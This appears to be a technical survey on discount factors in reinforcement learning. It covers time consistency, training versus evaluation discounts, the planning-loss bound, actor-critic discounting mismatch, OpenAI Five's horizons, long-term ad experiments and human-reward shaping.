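An agent with a constant discount factor gives two future outcomes the same relative weight however far away they are. If one reward arrives at step m and another at step n, the second reward's weight is γ^(n−m) times the first's, which doesn't depend on the present step. People, by contrast, often plan to resist a temptation and then give in, or notice a mistake as its consequences approach.

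If the car can take a gain at step 100 and a loss follows at step 700, then at step 0 the gain has a weight of 0.366 and the loss a weight of 0.00088. At step 100, the weights are 1 and 0.0024. The loss's weight is 0.24% of the gain's at both steps, so warning the car earlier doesn't change its choice. If it would take the gain at step 100, it already plans to do so at step 0. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) gives the same explanation for why an exponential discounter, an agent whose weights shrink by a constant factor per step, sticks to its plans.

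The loss does gain weight as it approaches, and the car will then give up more reward to avoid it, but its plan stays the same. If the car can escape at step 650 by giving up little reward, its plan at step 0 already included taking the gain first and escaping later. If taking the gain makes the loss unavoidable, the increasing weight has no effect.

*Hyperbolic discounting* instead gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ sets how steeply the weights fall. Suppose κ = 0.01 and an action brings a gain of 1, followed 600 steps later by a loss of 4. When the gain is 1,000 steps away, it is worth 0.09 and the loss 0.24, so the agent plans to refuse the action. When the gain is available immediately, it is worth 1 and the loss 0.57, so the agent takes the action. A hyperbolic discounter might therefore bind itself in advance, for example by blocking the action. A car with a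 constant γ would never have a reason to do this, because it doesn't expect to disagree with its later choices.

This property is called *time consistency*, and researchers usually count it as an advantage. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) warns that inconsistent discounting can lead to "extremely bad behavior". But a time-consistent agent also sticks to its plan when the plan is bad. In Denis's task, an agent with too low a γ stays at the small reward forever because it compares the same numbers every time it reconsiders.

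The simulation by Lamont and colleagues fits this account. They compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier and found no inconsistent action at any constant γ. One hyperbolic agent, with κ = 1.8, planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then wait for the large one. It did this for all 200 steps and never collected the large reward, which Lamont and colleagues call "eternally procrastinating". Hyperbolic discounting can produce such behaviour, but under their formula this agent should have started waiting immediately, because that was worth about 100 and taking the small reward first was worth about 89. Higher values of κ also made their agents more patient, when they should have made them less patient. Errors in the search are a likely cause of both results.

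*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes exponential discounting as the only consistent form. According to *Time Consistent Discounting*, this is true if the weights depend only on the delay, a result the economist Robert Strotz established in 1955. Weights may also depend on the agent's age. Lamont and colleagues tested a rule that gives a reward at step t the weight t^(−1.01), with t counted from the start of the agent's life. The relative weights of two fixed dates never change under this rule, so the agent is consistent and never departs from its plan. But a further delay of six steps matters less and less as t grows, so the agent becomes more far-sighted. Their agent took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes waited for the larger one, and finally waited every time, earning a total of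 15,412.

An agent's ranking of two options can reverse partway through a task if someone changes the discount factor γ, but not if γ stays constant. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), an agent with a constant factor of 0.75 ranks two options the same way at the first step and the second, while an agent that plans with one factor and then applies a lower one may abandon its plan halfway. An engineer who changes γ mid-task can therefore leave the agent with the losses from a plan it never completes.

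### When a low discount factor does no harm

Discounting can mislead an agent only if one course of action is ahead early and falls behind later. Let D_n be the first course's lead over the second in total undiscounted reward after step n. Its lead in discounted return is then

(1−γ)(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

If the first course never falls behind, every term is zero or positive, so the agent rates it at least as highly as the second at any γ. For example, an agent doesn't need a long horizon to prefer a driving style that is both faster and less likely to damage the car, so it can drive well in such tasks even with a very low γ.

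Designers can sometimes create this agreement by penalizing an early sign of the disaster. A penalty that arrives one minute after the action has to be 416 times the immediate gain to cancel it out. If the action reliably leads to a warning sign after one second, a penalty on the sign needs to be only 1.1 times the gain. The penalty for unsafe gaps between vehicles, described in the previous section, works this way. The method requires designers to know of a sign that comes well before the disaster. If the sign often appears without a disaster following, the penalty also discourages harmless behaviour.

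When an action could lead to a disaster much later, the agent can often still avoid the disaster in the meantime. The delay that matters is then the time between the last chance to avoid the disaster and the disaster itself. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't yet a disaster but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that hasn't reached a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They assume that disaster always follows within H* steps of entering such a state and calculate how large the penalty must be.

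In their setting, an agent that reaches disaster stays there and loses C at every step. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action that leads into an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever, while a safe action can always be followed by at least r_min for ever. The safe action has the higher return if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a C of 0.11 is enough when H* is 10 steps, but C has to be about 415 when H* is 600 steps. Because the agent loses C at every step from then on, a C of 415 is equivalent to a single loss of about 41,500, the same figure as for the risky habit above.

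A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 3.5 seconds, or 35 steps, and the weight at that delay is still 0.70. A γ of 0.99 therefore doesn't seriously hinder avoiding ordinary collisions. Thomas and colleagues used the same γ and a look-ahead of ten steps on four simulated robots, where the disaster was in most cases a fall. Their method earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than several existing methods. A short look-ahead suits these tasks because a robot that has lost its balance falls quickly, but a car that skips maintenance may pass its last chance to avoid a breakdown long before it happens.

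For slower disasters, designers can try to cancel the discount with a larger penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, any penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever avoidance is possible. So a γ below 1 doesn't by itself rule out safe behaviour. But the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. For the car, the penalty needed to cancel an immediate gain of 1 is 416 at a delay of one minute, about 173,000 at two minutes and about 12 trillion at five.

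Massiani and colleagues note that an arbitrarily large penalty may make an agent explore poorly and cause numerical problems during learning. Their main analysis assumes that each action has only one possible result, but on a real road, nearly every action carries some small risk of an immediate crash. With a penalty of 12 trillion, a one-in-a-billion risk lowers the expected return by 12,000, while all the car's future driving, at 1 per step, adds only 100. A penalty large enough to make the car avoid a crash five minutes away would therefore keep it from driving at all.

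## The discount factor as part of the goal and as a training aid

A reinforcement-learning project usually has two discount factors, even when its paper reports only one. The *training discount* is the γ inside the learning algorithm, and the *evaluation discount* is the γ people use to judge the finished policy. Knox warns against confusing the two and notes that the training discount should not be the higher one.

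If the car's γ of 0.99 is an evaluation discount, its designers are treating a crash a minute from now as mattering 0.24% as much as a crash now, which few of them would defend. γ could instead be a training discount, which is a setting of the algorithm, like the size of each learning step. The designers could then defend it by showing that the car drives well over whole journeys.

### When γ defines the goal

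In one of Knox's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing on the second. The right loop gives nothing on the first step and 2 on the second. Repeating the left loop forever is worth 1/(1−γ²) and repeating the right loop is worth 2γ/(1−γ²), so the left loop is better when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop is better when it is above. At γ = 0.4, the left loop is worth 1.19 and the right loop 0.95, although the left loop gives half as much reward per round. If 0.4 is the evaluation discount, a better learning algorithm won't lead the agent to the right loop, because the left loop is optimal under the objective the designers chose.

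Knox recommends judging every episodic task without discounting, because people do not evaluate outcomes with exponential discounting and because discounting makes the return harder to interpret. If the agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal, the undiscounted return is minus the travel time, so maximising the average return minimises the mean travel time. With γ = 0.99, the return after T steps is −(1 − 0.99^T)/0.01, which levels off near −100. A 600-step trip has a return of −99.8 and a 300-step trip has a return of −95.1, so halving the travel time barely changes the return.

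Discounting also changes which risks look worthwhile in this task. A route that always takes 400 steps scores −98.2. A route that is equally likely to take 100 or 1,000 steps scores −81.7 on average, so it ranks higher even though its mean is 550 steps. A designer who wanted the shortest mean time has therefore specified a different goal, probably without noticing.

Passengers would rather arrive early, and designers can write that preference into the reward, as the loss of 1 per step does, and choose its size. They can't use a discount factor to adjust that preference alone, because it shrinks every later reward at the same rate, whether the reward stands for a late arrival or a pedestrian's death.

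*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* follows the same principle and scores drives without discounting. Knox reports that seven of the nine published reward functions that allow the comparison give a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. So an evaluation discount factor of 1 doesn't make a goal correct. Lowering it wouldn't fix these functions either, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash at the end of a drive more than the gains before it.

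Discounting is harder to judge in tasks without an end. Knox calls it a "seemingly necessary evil" in them, since it keeps the return finite, but he also presents an argument against it from a 2019 paper by Naik and colleagues, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. If the policy is a neural network that cannot act perfectly in every state, one version of the network may have a higher discounted return than another from one starting point but a lower return from a different one, so neither is best overall. Designers can get a single ranking by specifying how often the agent starts at each point. But at γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight falls on the first 459 steps, or 46 seconds of driving. A machine that runs for months may spend nearly all its time in states it never reaches in those 46 seconds, and its behaviour in those states would hardly affect the ranking.

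### Why training with a lower γ can help

Suppose the designers judge whole journeys without discounting. In practice, training with γ = 1 often produces a worse policy by that standard than training with a lower γ, even though γ = 1 makes the algorithm optimise exactly what the designers want.

One cause is noise, because the algorithm estimates returns from a limited number of runs and a long sum of rewards varies more between runs than a short one. If every reward contains an independent random error with a variance of 1, the undiscounted return over 2,000 steps has a variance of 2,000. At γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, so an average over one-fortieth as many runs is equally precise. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect with simulated robots by running a fixed, partly trained policy 20 times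 from the same starting state. At γ = 1 the variance of the return rose steeply with the length of the run, but at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low.

A lower γ also works as a penalty on large estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimated value V of each state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. They proved that training with γ produces the same sequence of estimates as training with the higher evaluation discount γ_eval and an added penalty of λV², where

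λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

The equivalence also requires multiplying the rewards by γ_eval/γ and dividing the learning rate by the same number. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.1. Suppose the reward is 1 and the estimates for the current and next states are both 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correction is 1 + 45 − 50 = −4. With 0.99, it is 1.1 + 49.5 − 50 = 0.6, and subtracting the penalty of 5 gives −4.4. The smaller learning rate divides this by 1.1, which gives −4 again.

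Statisticians call such penalties *regularisation* and use them when data are scarce, so that a few unusual results don't produce extreme estimates. The penalty applies once per visit to a state, so states that rarely appear in the data receive little of it. Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

The third cause concerns agents that first build a model of the world from data and then plan as if the model were exact. Errors in the model can make a bad policy look excellent. The more policies the planner may choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks good because of such an error, a problem known as *overfitting*. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that γ controls how many policies the planner may choose from. They kept the rewards fixed and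 considered every policy that would be optimal for at least one way the world might respond to the agent's actions.

At γ = 0, if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, the set of policies that can be optimal gains members and never loses any. The proof starts with a world in which a policy is optimal at a low γ, then makes the agent stay where it is with a certain probability at each step. In this slower world, the same policy is optimal at a higher γ. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided the agent can't earn the maximum reward in every state. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

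### The planning-loss bound

Jiang and colleagues combined the costs and benefits of a short horizon in one inequality. The *planning loss* is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best one in the real world, measured with the evaluation discount and from the starting state where the shortfall is largest. Let H_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval) and H = 1/(1−γ) be the two effective horizons, R_max the largest possible reward, and n the number of samples for each combination of state and action. Rewards are never negative and the agent knows them exactly, so only its picture of how the world responds comes from data. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

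loss ≤ R_max(H_eval − H) + 2R_max H² √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first part, the horizon term, is the cost of ignoring later rewards. It falls to zero when γ reaches γ_eval, and it does not depend on the amount of data. The second part, the estimation term, is the cost of planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate.

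The table gives the bound for a task with 10 states, two actions, a largest reward of 1, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and δ = 0.05. It uses the maximum |Π| of 1,024 at every γ, which slightly overstates the bound when γ is low.

| Samples per state and action | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **98.7** | 106.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 98.2 | **95.2** | 522 |
| 100,000 | 98.1 | **91.7** | 165 |
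| 1,000,000 | 98.0 | 90.5 | **52.2** |
| 10,000,000 | 98.0 | 90.2 | **16.5** |

With 10,000 samples, γ = 0.9 has a horizon term of 90 and an estimation term of 5.2. At γ = 0.99, the horizon term is zero, but the estimation term is 522. The best of the three γ values rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as the number of samples grows.

No policy in this task can lose more than 100, so most of these figures guarantee almost nothing. The bound is useful for showing the direction of the effect, but it is too loose for calculating a setting. The horizon term is also a worst case. It counts everything beyond the shorter horizon as lost, although a policy learned at γ = 0.9 may be identical to the one that is best at 0.99. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for properties of a task's rewards and dynamics that keep this loss low when the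 model is accurate.

*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) gives a newer bound that accounts for the task's Blackwell discount factor and for how much the agent's actions change what happens next. If actions hardly affect the next state, an inaccurate model does little damage and the estimation term is small. The new bound is tighter than the 2015 bound only if the model's quality meets a certain condition. It also requires knowledge of the real world that the agent doesn't have, so it too can only guide rules of thumb.

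### Tests with scarce data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with 10 states and two actions. For each task they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. They planned with γ between 0 and 0.99 and evaluated each resulting policy in the true task at γ = 0.99. The best training discount, averaged over the tasks, was between 0.4 and 0.65 for every size of data set, far below the evaluation discount. The best training discount rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every task.

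Random tasks of this kind favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five states chosen at random out of ten, so the effects of a decision fade within a few steps and planning further ahead gains little. In Denis's distracting task, where the large reward is many steps away, an agent with γ = 0.5 would never pursue it, no matter how much data it had. The experiment shows that an inaccurate model is a good reason to use a short horizon, but not that 0.5 is a sensible value for other tasks.

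The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the planner could only sample it. In a puzzle that usually lasts hundreds of steps, Jiang and colleagues let a planner simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures and varied how many steps it looked ahead. The planner always earned the most at a medium depth of at most 20 steps, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. They also credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss when the error comes from the planner's own approximations.

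Later studies refined the rule that more knowledge justifies a longer horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculated a similar bound for random tasks. The bound was lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at the full evaluation discount with more than 900,000. In *POMRL* (2022), good prior knowledge of how the world responds reduced the loss and raised the best γ, as extra data does. Using one γ for the whole task may also be too crude. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how large the model's accumulated error is around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

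Amit and colleagues then moved from small tasks to simulated robots. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, trained 20 agents per setting, and judged each by its undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. With all 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. They found that results varied widely between robots, and they advise searching for the best γ for each task and amount of data.

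They also compared lowering γ with keeping it at 0.999 and adding a conventional penalty on the size of the network's parameters. The penalty was better on some robots and worse on others. In small grid worlds the two methods did about equally well, and combining them could work better than either alone. This weakens the case for training with a low γ, because if the benefit comes from regularisation, a designer can sometimes get it from another penalty and keep the long horizon.

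A designer can tune the training discount while still scoring policies with the evaluation discount. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned on two of them with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy at γ = 0.99 in a model built from the third. Averaged over 10,000 random tasks, the γ selected this way performed nearly as well as the best fixed value at every data size, which no single fixed value did. However, a model built from little data understates how random the world is, so a myopic policy may score too well in it.

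### Discounting the critic but not the actor

Many current algorithms combine a *critic*, which estimates returns, with an *actor*, the policy, which training shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. In theory, both should discount. If the goal is the discounted return from the start of the episode, a decision at step t affects it only with weight γ^t, so the actor's update at that step should shrink by the same factor. At γ = 0.99 and step 500, the weight is 0.0066, and the actor would learn almost nothing from the later part of an episode.

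Most programmers leave this factor out, as Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Every step then counts equally in the actor's updates, but the critic still discounts the rewards that come after that step. A car trained this way learns as much from a step in the fifth minute of a drive as from one in the first second, but it is no more far-sighted.

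The mismatch also makes it less clear that γ defines the agent's goal. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Nota and Thomas that the mixed update does not, in general, move towards the maximum of any fixed objective. Nota and Thomas also constructed a case where it leads to a policy that performs poorly whether or not rewards are discounted. So for many agents in use, nobody can state exactly what quantity training maximises.

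Zhang and colleagues asked why the mismatch works so well. They trained six simulated robots with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, using episodes of at most 1,000 steps and averaging 30 runs per setting. They first measured performance by undiscounted return and varied the critic's γ between 0.95 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and raising γ to 1 usually lowered the return.

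Noise explains only part of this. When Zhang and colleagues made the critic's updates less noisy, a γ below 1 was still better. They then gave the critic extra samples at every state, which ought to make its estimates more reliable. This worked roughly as expected at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks, which suggests that the critic's estimates were poor for states outside its training data.

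In a further test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the discount with a fixed horizon of H steps, so the critic predicted the plain sum of the next H rewards. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, a medium H usually worked best. When it learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps, whatever the value of H, the shorter ones lost their advantage and H = 1,024 was nearly always among the best. They conclude that the network needs different internal features for different horizons, and that those for long horizons may be harder to learn. This difficulty lies in the learning method, so a better method might remove it.

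They then made the discounted return the goal instead, and tested two robots with six values of γ each, for 12 cases in total. Standard PPO, which omits the factor γ^t in the actor, achieved a higher discounted return than the theoretically correct version in 8 of the 12 cases, even though the correct version is designed to maximise that return. The later steps apparently helped the network learn useful features, although they hardly counted in the score.

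To test this, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γ^t drops below 0.05, which is 299 steps at γ = 0.99. Training on the later steps therefore pushed the agent towards the opposite of what the early steps required. Standard PPO, which leaves out the factor γ^t, did much worse than the version that includes it in 10 of the 12 cases. Leaving out the factor therefore helps if late situations call for the same behaviour as early ones, as in steady walking, but can greatly reduce performance if they don't.

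### Routing puzzles where short-sightedness costs reward

Li and colleagues designed tasks in which a good early decision may bring a reward only a thousand steps later, whereas a walking robot's bad step has consequences almost at once. In the first task, a simulated robot drives around a map with 15 zones and has up to 2,000 steps to visit them all. It gets a reward of 1 for each new zone and a bonus for time left over. In a harder version, every zone has its own deadline, and the episode ends as soon as the robot misses one. In a third task, the robot has to give six zones the same colour by driving over them. The map changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

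In one experiment, PPO agents trained with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 or 1 (effective horizons of 100 steps, 400 steps and no limit) were all judged by undiscounted return. Training with a γ below 1 gave better final results on all three tasks, especially on the one with deadlines. Taken alone, this result supports the view that γ is a training aid.

Li and colleagues then modified the critic to learn both the mean and the spread of the return, and to make more cautious updates where the spread is large. With this change, training at γ = 1 matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on all three tasks, although it needed more experience. The modified critic brought no benefit at γ = 0.99, so the improvement on the deadline task probably comes from the longer horizon. They also built a two-level agent, in which the upper level picks the next zone to maximise undiscounted reward and the lower level drives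 there.

The table gives the average return over 500 runs, with each agent scored once at γ = 0.99 and once at γ = 1.

| Task | Evaluation discount | PPO trained at γ = 0.99 | Modified PPO trained at γ = 1 | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route with deadlines | 0.99 | **1.12** | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Route with deadlines | 1 | 14.15 | 16.19 | **21.95** |
| Route without deadlines | 0.99 | **1.13** | 0.66 | 0.81 |
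| Route without deadlines | 1 | 23.48 | 23.36 | **24.24** |
| Colour matching | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.32 | **0.93** |
| Colour matching | 1 | 16.45 | 16.33 | **18.95** |

On the deadline task, the agent trained at γ = 0.99 scores best of the three when rewards are discounted at 0.99 and worst when they are not discounted. It has learned its training objective well, but that objective ranks the three agents in the wrong order. On one map, two zones were close to their deadlines at the start. The agents trained without discounting always went to those two first. The agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most soon missed a deadline.

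On the route without deadlines, the discounted agent visited the first few zones faster than the two-level agent but often left remote ones until the end, and it took longer to finish. Its undiscounted return was only about 3% lower. Colour matching doesn't fit the explanation, because the two-level agent does better under both evaluation discounts, so discounting can't be PPO's only weakness there. The two-level agent also has an advantage unrelated to γ, since its designers specified that zones are what matters.

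The effect of γ on planning can set in suddenly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that considers only reward with one that also values information, on tasks where the agent can make observations before it commits. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically. Both made about two observations in one task and six in another, and the horizon was too short for as many observations as a reliable answer required. The result was similar at 0.95. At 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rate was 22 and 7 percentage points higher in the two tasks, about the same lead as without discounting. In a third, simpler task, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

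### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system of neural networks, to play Dota 2, a strategy game between two teams of five. The system chooses an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times in an average 45-minute game. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was 0.5 seconds, according to OpenAI.

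Even at γ = 0.9997, the end of an average game has a weight of only 0.25% at the start, about the same as the car's event a minute away. At 0.998, the weight is less than 10⁻¹⁷. OpenAI saw signs of planning in the agents' play. They were mediocre at collecting gold from small enemies but often gave up such gains to win control of the map, as professional players do. OpenAI observed this in one system and did not compare it with play at a lower γ.

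Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) compared training horizons in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They express the effective horizon in seconds as T/(1 − γ), where T is the step length of 0.133 seconds. (A γ of 0.9997 gives a horizon of 7.4 minutes, and the half-life is about 69% of the horizon.) They took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons, including 180 seconds as a control. They then measured how often each new agent beat the original. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest ones tested, of 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller.

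Win rate doesn't include a discount, so it is an independent measure of the training discount, and by that measure a higher γ worked better. Berner and colleagues started from a skilled agent because they expected only an agent that already plays well to plan for the long term. The result therefore doesn't show that a beginner should train with a 12-minute horizon. It also doesn't show which decisions improved.

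The scale of the project fits the planning-loss bound, although the bound doesn't cover neural networks playing against themselves. OpenAI Five learned from batches of one to three million steps for ten months, so estimation errors limited it much less than they limited experiments with 200,000 steps in total. Amit and colleagues trace the practice of raising γ as an agent learns back to 1997 work by Prokhorov and Wunsch, and they cite a 2018 method by Xu and colleagues that adjusts γ automatically during training.

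### What a low training discount cannot teach

A low training discount is defensible when data are scarce, the designers judge the policy without discounting, and their tests run long enough to include the consequences they care about. With more data, the estimation errors shrink and the policy approaches the one that is optimal at the training discount. The training discount then becomes part of the goal in practice, even if the designers meant it only as a training aid. They can check for this by raising γ and measuring the undiscounted result again. A worse result is not conclusive, because the algorithm may be at fault. On Li and colleagues' puzzles, ordinary PPO failed at γ = 1 but a modified version succeeded.

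Training with a short horizon can still produce good long-term behaviour if a nearer reward encourages the same behaviour. OpenAI Five received rewards for gold, kills and survival as well as for winning. These nearer rewards evidently contributed much to the learning, since an earlier one-on-one version that OpenAI trained on wins and losses alone learned about ten times more slowly and reached a clearly lower level of skill.

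Suppose instead that the car chooses between two actions that lead to the same rewards for 600 steps, after which one of them causes a loss of L. At γ = 0.99, the estimated returns differ by 0.0024L. With the independent errors assumed earlier, over runs of 2,000 steps, discounting cuts the standard deviation of the return from 45 to 7, but it also makes the difference that the algorithm has to detect 416 times smaller. Detecting it therefore takes about 4,300 times as many runs as it would without discounting. For an effect ten steps away, discounting instead reduces the number of runs needed to about one thirty-third. A training discount of 0.99 makes effects easier to learn if they occur within about 183 steps, or 18 seconds, and harder to learn if they occur later.

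With unlimited data, the algorithm would learn the figure of 0.0024L exactly, but the car would still accept the loss in exchange for any immediate gain above that figure. The horizon term in the planning-loss bound accounts for this problem, and it does not depend on the amount of data, n.

A critic that recognises a warning sign still discounts the crash that follows. If a dashboard light comes on one second after the fatal action, a critic trained at γ = 0.99 learns that the light predicts the crash, but lowers the value of that state by only 0.0027L because the crash is still 59 seconds away. The light changes the car's decision only if the designers attach a reward to it or the car uses a longer-horizon estimate of the future, as the planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does when it adds a long-term value to the rewards of its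 next few steps.

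## Short horizons in products, human feedback and language models

An agent can neglect later outcomes even with a γ of 1, if its episodes end too early or its reward reflects only first impressions. A company can also neglect them without using reinforcement learning. A higher γ would have changed nothing in most of the cases below, and in one case it made the agents much worse at their task.

### Advertising on search pages

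Websites usually test a change by showing it to randomly chosen users for a short time and comparing them with users who see the old version. Anything that happens after the test doesn't affect the decision, just as rewards after the end of an episode don't count toward an agent's return. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) showed that short tests can mislead a company about how many ads to display. People who see poor ads on Google's results pages gradually become less likely to click on ads, which the paper calls *ads blindness*. Good ads have the opposite effect, *ads sightedness*.

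Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, but ad blindness gradually lowers it by 8%. About 63% of that loss arrives in the first 60 days, and 63% of the remainder in the next 60. A one-week test would show a gain of about 4%. The gain would disappear after 59 days, and after six months revenue would be 2.6% below its old level.

Running the test for longer doesn't isolate this effect, because seasonal shifts and other changes to the site can easily hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One is to show both groups identical ads after the test, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw before. The other gives results while the test is still running. Each day, the changed ads are also shown to a new random group of users who almost always see the old ones. This group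 and the long-term test group see the same version that day, so a difference in clicks between them reflects what the long-term group has learned.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Most of their studies took about three months. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a roughly exponential curve. The quality of the ads, including the pages they led to, determined whether this willingness rose or fell. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures.

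However, fewer ads aren't always better in the long run. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment by Sahni and Zhang on a group of search engine users. For two months, the search engine showed half of them fewer prominent ads by moving 17% of the ads that would have appeared in the main column to the side of the page. These users didn't seem more satisfied, and after a delay they began using the search engine less, a drop that persisted. This is compatible with Google's findings if the displaced ads were useful, but a company that assumed the long-term effects of ads are always harmful would have wrongly predicted that usage would rise.

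Other companies face the same trade-off. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement as objectives that often conflict, and reports experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a randomised field experiment in an Android app store to study whether the revenue from additional sponsored results comes at the expense of users.

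Google's tests did not use a discount factor, so Google addressed the problem by measuring for longer and then building a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measurements. A discount factor γ would matter if a learning agent chose the number of ads for each search. For a user who makes ten searches a day, three months is about 900 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a click lost after three months has a weight of about 0.0001. Raising γ to 0.9992 would increase the weight to almost one half, but only if each user's episode lasted for months. If an episode covered a single visit, the lost click would fall outside it at any γ.

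### People who reward an agent while it learns

In *interactive shaping*, a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts, for example by pressing one of two keys. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier systems of this kind discounted heavily, mostly with a γ of 0.9 or less. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 13% of its value.

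Knox and Stone justify this heavy discounting by noting that human trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Some gave more positive reward even though their agents played Tetris terribly. If a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, this excess of positive reward can create a *positive circuit*, a loop that brings the agent a net gain on every round. With γ = 1, repeating the loop forever has an infinite return, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal, however large the reward there.

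A γ slightly below 1 can also make an agent circle forever instead of going to the goal. Suppose a trainer gives an average reward of 0.5 per step in a loop, 1 per step on the correct 19-step path, and an extra 10 at the goal. At γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 5 and the path is worth 10, so the agent heads for the goal. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50 and the path 26, so the agent circles. It maximises its return correctly, but the trainer meant the rewards only as approval or disapproval of individual moves.

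Knox and Stone first tested this with reward models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. But those people had trained agents with γ = 0 and may have adapted their rewards to a short-sighted learner. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent live in a maze of 30 cells, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agents' success fell as γ rose, and agents with γ at 0.9 or 1 were significantly less likely to reach the goal five times than agents with γ = 0. In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit. Most people training agents with the highest γ values gave more punishment than reward, apparently to adapt, but this didn't reliably remove the circuits.

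The researchers then turned the maze into a continuing task. An agent that reached the goal returned to the start, and the rewards that followed still counted towards its earlier decisions. In the example above, repeating the path forever is worth 148 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for circling. With 107 new trainers, agents with γ = 0.99 fully succeeded most often, although the difference from lower values was not significant.

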